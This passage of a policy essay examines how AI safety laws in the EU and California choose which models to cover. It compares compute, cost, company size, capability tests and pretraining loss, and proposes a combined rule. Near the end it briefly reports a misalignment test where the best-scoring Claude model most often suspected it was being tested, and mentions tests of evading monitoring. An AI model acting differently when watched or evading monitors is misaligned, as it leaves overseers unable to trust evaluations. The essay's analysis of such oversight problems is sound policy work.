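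The Commission has not yet used this power to move the threshold. In the 28 months since the Act came into force in August 2024, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about 200-fold at Epoch AI's central rate of tenfold a year, or fivefold at the low end of its range. Even a well-chosen new threshold would start to go out of date while Parliament and the Council considered it, because at the central rate the compute needed falls 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

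People who want to move the line also disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the Act was meant to. Anthropic wants the threshold in American law lowered to 10^25.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, advised the Commission to review the threshold regularly, with help from expert groups. They also proposed that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. If the law applied the threshold in force on the day of that commitment, a developer would know before training whether it was covered, even if a review changed the threshold during the run.

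California's procedure is slower. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must send recommendations to the Legislature every year, and only the Legislature can change the definitions. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports showed nothing filed. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute and revenue over any measure that requires a finished model.

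The California Department of Technology accepted public input for its first report until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year fell below the line. If the Legislature acts on the report in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the input closed. In that time, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 38 at Epoch AI's central rate and by a factor of three at its low rate. The new line would then have to last at least another year.

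Lawmakers could shorten the delay by writing a schedule for lowering the line into the law. Suppose the line falls threefold every year unless the regulator stops it. A line correctly set at 10^26 would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model had fallen tenfold a year, the line would be 11 times too high, instead of 100 times too high without the schedule. If that compute had fallen only twofold a year, the line would be a little over two times too low. Developers would know the figures years ahead, but more small firms would cross the line each year, so the schedule would need to be paired with a test of company size.

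A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations may eventually miss every frontier developer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's December post, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. It would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

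### Effective compute

A line in effective compute would adjust for better training methods. But if the regulator applies the same efficiency gain to every developer, multiplying everyone's compute by ten, for example, is the same as dividing the line by ten. To improve on simply lowering the line, the regulator has to measure each developer's own gain.

In the earlier example of a leader ten times as efficient as a laggard, the leader's 5 × 10^25 operations count as 5 × 10^26 in effective compute, while the laggard's model stays at 2 × 10^26. A line at 3 × 10^26, the level at which models become dangerous in the example, would cover the leader's model and exempt the laggard's, which no line in ordinary compute can do. But if the regulator estimated the leader's efficiency advantage at five times instead of ten, the leader's model would count as only 2.5 × 10^26 and fall below the line.

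The developer is in the best position to measure its own efficiency gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure theirs every few months. But a company that wants to stay below the line has a reason to report a low number, and it might be able to do so without lying. Some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a test on small models could miss most of the gain. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to see such effects, which would also help a regulator.

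Outsiders have less information, since Epoch AI's method needs a finished model and a compute figure that most companies keep secret. Patel and Han could run their own experiments because they studied public methods and datasets. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European line, and their results don't cover anyone's private data or methods.

Even inspectors with access to a company's internal data may not be able to measure precisely how much AI is speeding up its research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw internal data on performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times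 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR measured the speed of progress rather than training efficiency, but a regulator would need much the same evidence. If the regulator's estimate of the leader's tenfold gain were proportionally as uncertain as METR's, the range would run from 5.5 to 14.5. The leader's model is dangerous only if the gain is above six, and part of the range is below that, so a company could challenge the finding with some hope of success.

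### Lines that follow the frontier

A line at a fixed fraction of the largest training run keeps the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a line at one tenth would cover 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers would not know where the line was, because they keep their compute totals secret from each other. The regulator would have to collect the totals and publish the largest one, perhaps once a year.

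One company could also move the line for everybody by training a larger model. If it used 10^28 operations, the line would rise to 10^27 and probably exempt every Claude model released so far. The line would rise with the biggest spender's budget, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger.

Lawmakers could rank models by ability instead, which would deal with an efficient leader. 机器之心 gives recent scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, Opus 5.5 scored 177.4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6. A law that covered released models within five points of the best would include all four. It would no longer cover Fable 5, at 169.9, even though that model was only five months old and had lost none of its abilities.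 (The comparison with OpenAI is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup.)

If unreleased models count, the law would instead exempt every released model on the chart. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3, which would put the cutoff five points lower, at 181.3. A model's rank also depends on what rivals have built by the time it is ranked, so its developer can't know the rank before training.

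The US government tried a different reference point in the Framework for AI Diffusion, an export-control rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May. The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open models, whose weights are published, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so the line would rise as open models improved. The department reasoned that blocking the export of a closed model achieves little if foreign buyers can download something better.

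Open models make a convenient benchmark because anyone can test them, and many developers publish enough to estimate their compute. Indexing the threshold to open models also makes sense for export controls, which aim to keep an ability away from certain buyers, but it would work badly in a safety law. If one developer released an open model that could help make a pathogen, every closed model with the same ability would become exempt, and its developer would no longer have to report accidents or protect users.

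### Training cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 paired its threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test of $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The bill would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold could change only with inflation. Using market prices treats a company with cheap in-house chips the same as one that rents, and lets an outsider calculate the cost from chip records.

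The cost condition protects developers with modest budgets as chips get cheaper, because the law doesn't cover training runs that cost less than $100 million. But it also weakens the law. At mid-October 2026 prices, 10^26 operations cost $150–250 million, so the cost test would exempt nobody above the compute line. If rental prices then fell as fast as chip prices, by about a third a year, that cost would reach $100 million in 1 to 2.3 years. After that, coverage would depend on the cost test, and the amount of compute $100 million buys would grow by 49% a year. By late 2031, a model could use 2.9 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. Over the same five years, better algorithms would lower the compute needed for a dangerous ability.

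Short-term price swings can also change whether a model is covered, even if its risk stays the same. Training with 10^26 operations on H100s at half their peak speed would have cost about $96 million at SemiAnalysis's one-year rental rate for October 2025, and $154 million at the transaction price a year later. The same model would have been exempt in the first year and covered in the second.

### Company size

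Tests of revenue or research spending apply to the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They point out that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, such as how it protects its models from theft and what it does with them before release. They suggest deciding which companies to cover based on their annual spending on AI research and development.

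A company-based law would fix one of the gaps in SB 53, because its duties could apply to all of a company's models, including those below the compute line. A large developer would remain covered even if better algorithms reduced the compute it needed, and a small developer would not become covered just because chips got cheaper.

Company size is also easy to establish before training starts, because a company knows its previous year's revenue and auditors can confirm the figure. Spending on AI research is harder to check, because ordinary accounts rarely separate it from other research and companies can dispute what counts. But a spending test would cover well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell, which a revenue test misses.

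California could still adopt a spending test. Its Department of Technology must recommend how to define "large frontier developer" so that the term covers "well-resourced" companies, and "well-resourced" need not mean high revenue. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's policy for years.

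A test based on company size would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The developer with a $10 million budget in the earlier worked example would be exempt as long as it stayed small, and every improvement in algorithms would let more companies like it train a dangerous model.

### Capability tests

Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability works despite both drifts, because the result doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used or what it paid. The European Commission can already designate capable models, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

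Capability tests, though, need staff to run them and a model that already exists. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models above 10^25 operations in 2026, or about one per staff member. The unit could hardly test every model below the line as well, so it needs a quick way to choose which ones to test. Capability tests therefore work better as a second step after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

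### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that comes between compute and capability tests. In pre-training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the ones before it. Its loss is the average, over all tokens, of

−ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e raised to the power of the loss. Better predictions lower the loss, whether they come from more compute, better data or a better method.

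*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI's abilities come mainly from this skill at prediction, and that developers should compare models by it. The central proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

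That could happen soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had a loss of 0.732. OpenAI would reach the range in two and a half to four months at the recent rate, but in about one and a half to two and a half years at the older rate. The acceleration is uncertain. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that it is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out, and notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

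Pachocki is proposing a limit on development, but a law could use the same number to decide which models to cover. A developer that used more compute because chips were cheap would be covered only if its model was good, and a leading developer could not avoid coverage by training more efficiently. Regulators would have the result before reinforcement learning started, and scaling laws might give them a forecast before pre-training.

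Outsiders can't currently compare one company's loss with another's. OpenAI measures it on text from its own code, while Anthropic uses different data, and the companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would report a loss per token of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 would report 0.69, apparently inside Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit for this reason. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove this tokenization difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text.

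Reinforcement learning is a more serious difficulty and the first objection in Kaplan's reply. 机器之心 reports the figures below. The loss comes from OpenAI's data, and the ability score from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A line at a loss of 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the most capable model of the four. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss usually gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator could therefore treat a low loss as a reason to examine a model, but should not exempt a model because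 its loss is high.

Developers can also easily make a model's loss worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler change to the last stage of pre-training or to the training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer wouldn't lose sales by raising it. Kaplan argues that a general ability score is harder to fake, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. That is true for ordinary skills, but a developer could more easily hide an ability that few customers want, such as designing pathogens.

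According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it and believes that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also cites weaker evidence from an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Scores for four recent Claude models fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that stronger pre-training helps. But there are only four models, and the one with the best score was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

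Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues support limits on perplexity as one measure among several. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a score of the model's abilities after training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could make such figures easier to check, including for unreleased models.

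### A combined rule

Compute, company size and ability each make up for some of the others' weaknesses. A law could combine them as follows:

- Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations notifies the regulator and sends in some test results.
- The full duties, such as a safety framework and outside evaluation, apply only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
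- If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the full duties apply whatever its compute and whatever the size of its developer.

The size limits come from Anthropic's June proposal. The table applies the rule to four invented developers and compares it with California's current law, assuming none of them has trained a larger model.

| Developer | Training compute | Size | Dangerous? | California now | Combined rule |
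|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient leader | 7 × 10^25 | $5 billion AI revenue | Yes | No duties | Full duties |
| Modest developer | 1.5 × 10^26 | $80 million revenue, $400 million AI budget | No | Lighter duties | Notice and test results |
| Small developer | 8 × 10^24 | No revenue, $20 million AI budget | Yes | No duties | Nothing until someone tests the model, then full duties |
| Large company with a harmless model | 3 × 10^26 | $50 billion revenue, $1.5 billion AI budget | No | Heavier duties | Full duties |

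The rule corrects California's worst mistake, missing a leading company that trains its models efficiently. The company knows before training that it will be covered, and the regulator can check its revenue and chip records without measuring its efficiency.

The modest developer's burden would be about as light as it is now. If its model turned out to be dangerous, the test results should reveal that and trigger the full duties. But a developer that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones, so the regulator would have to repeat some of them.

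The large company has the full duties even though its model is harmless. This error is fairly cheap, because compliance at the $2 million a year used in an earlier example would cost less than half a percent of the $450–750 million needed to rent chips for the run. The regulator could lift the duties after testing the model itself. It should not rely on the company's own results, because the company would then gain from a poor score.

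The remaining error is failing to catch a small developer's dangerous model. The capability test formally applies to the model, but the developer doesn't have to notify anyone, so nobody has a particular reason to run the test. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can examine the model, but by then it's too late to withdraw it. If the developer keeps the model private, the regulator may learn of it only after an incident.

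Lowering the notification line to 10^24 operations would catch this model and put little burden on other developers, who would only have to file a notice. But it would not be enough for long. Training the model costs $12–20 million at October 2026 rents. If algorithms improve tenfold in a year and operations get a third cheaper, training an equally dangerous model a year later would take 8 × 10^23 operations, which is below the new line, and cost about $1 million. Each further cut would require notices from more developers whose models could not hurt anyone, and eventually the regulator could not read them all.

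The combined rule gives the regulator some warning if a large developer reaches the dangerous ability first, but none if a small developer does. Suppose the leader's model, trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, is the first to show the ability. At the rates Scher found for developers catching up with earlier models, others could match it with less than 10^25 operations after about six to eight months. In that time, the regulator would know which ability to look for and could test new open models for it.
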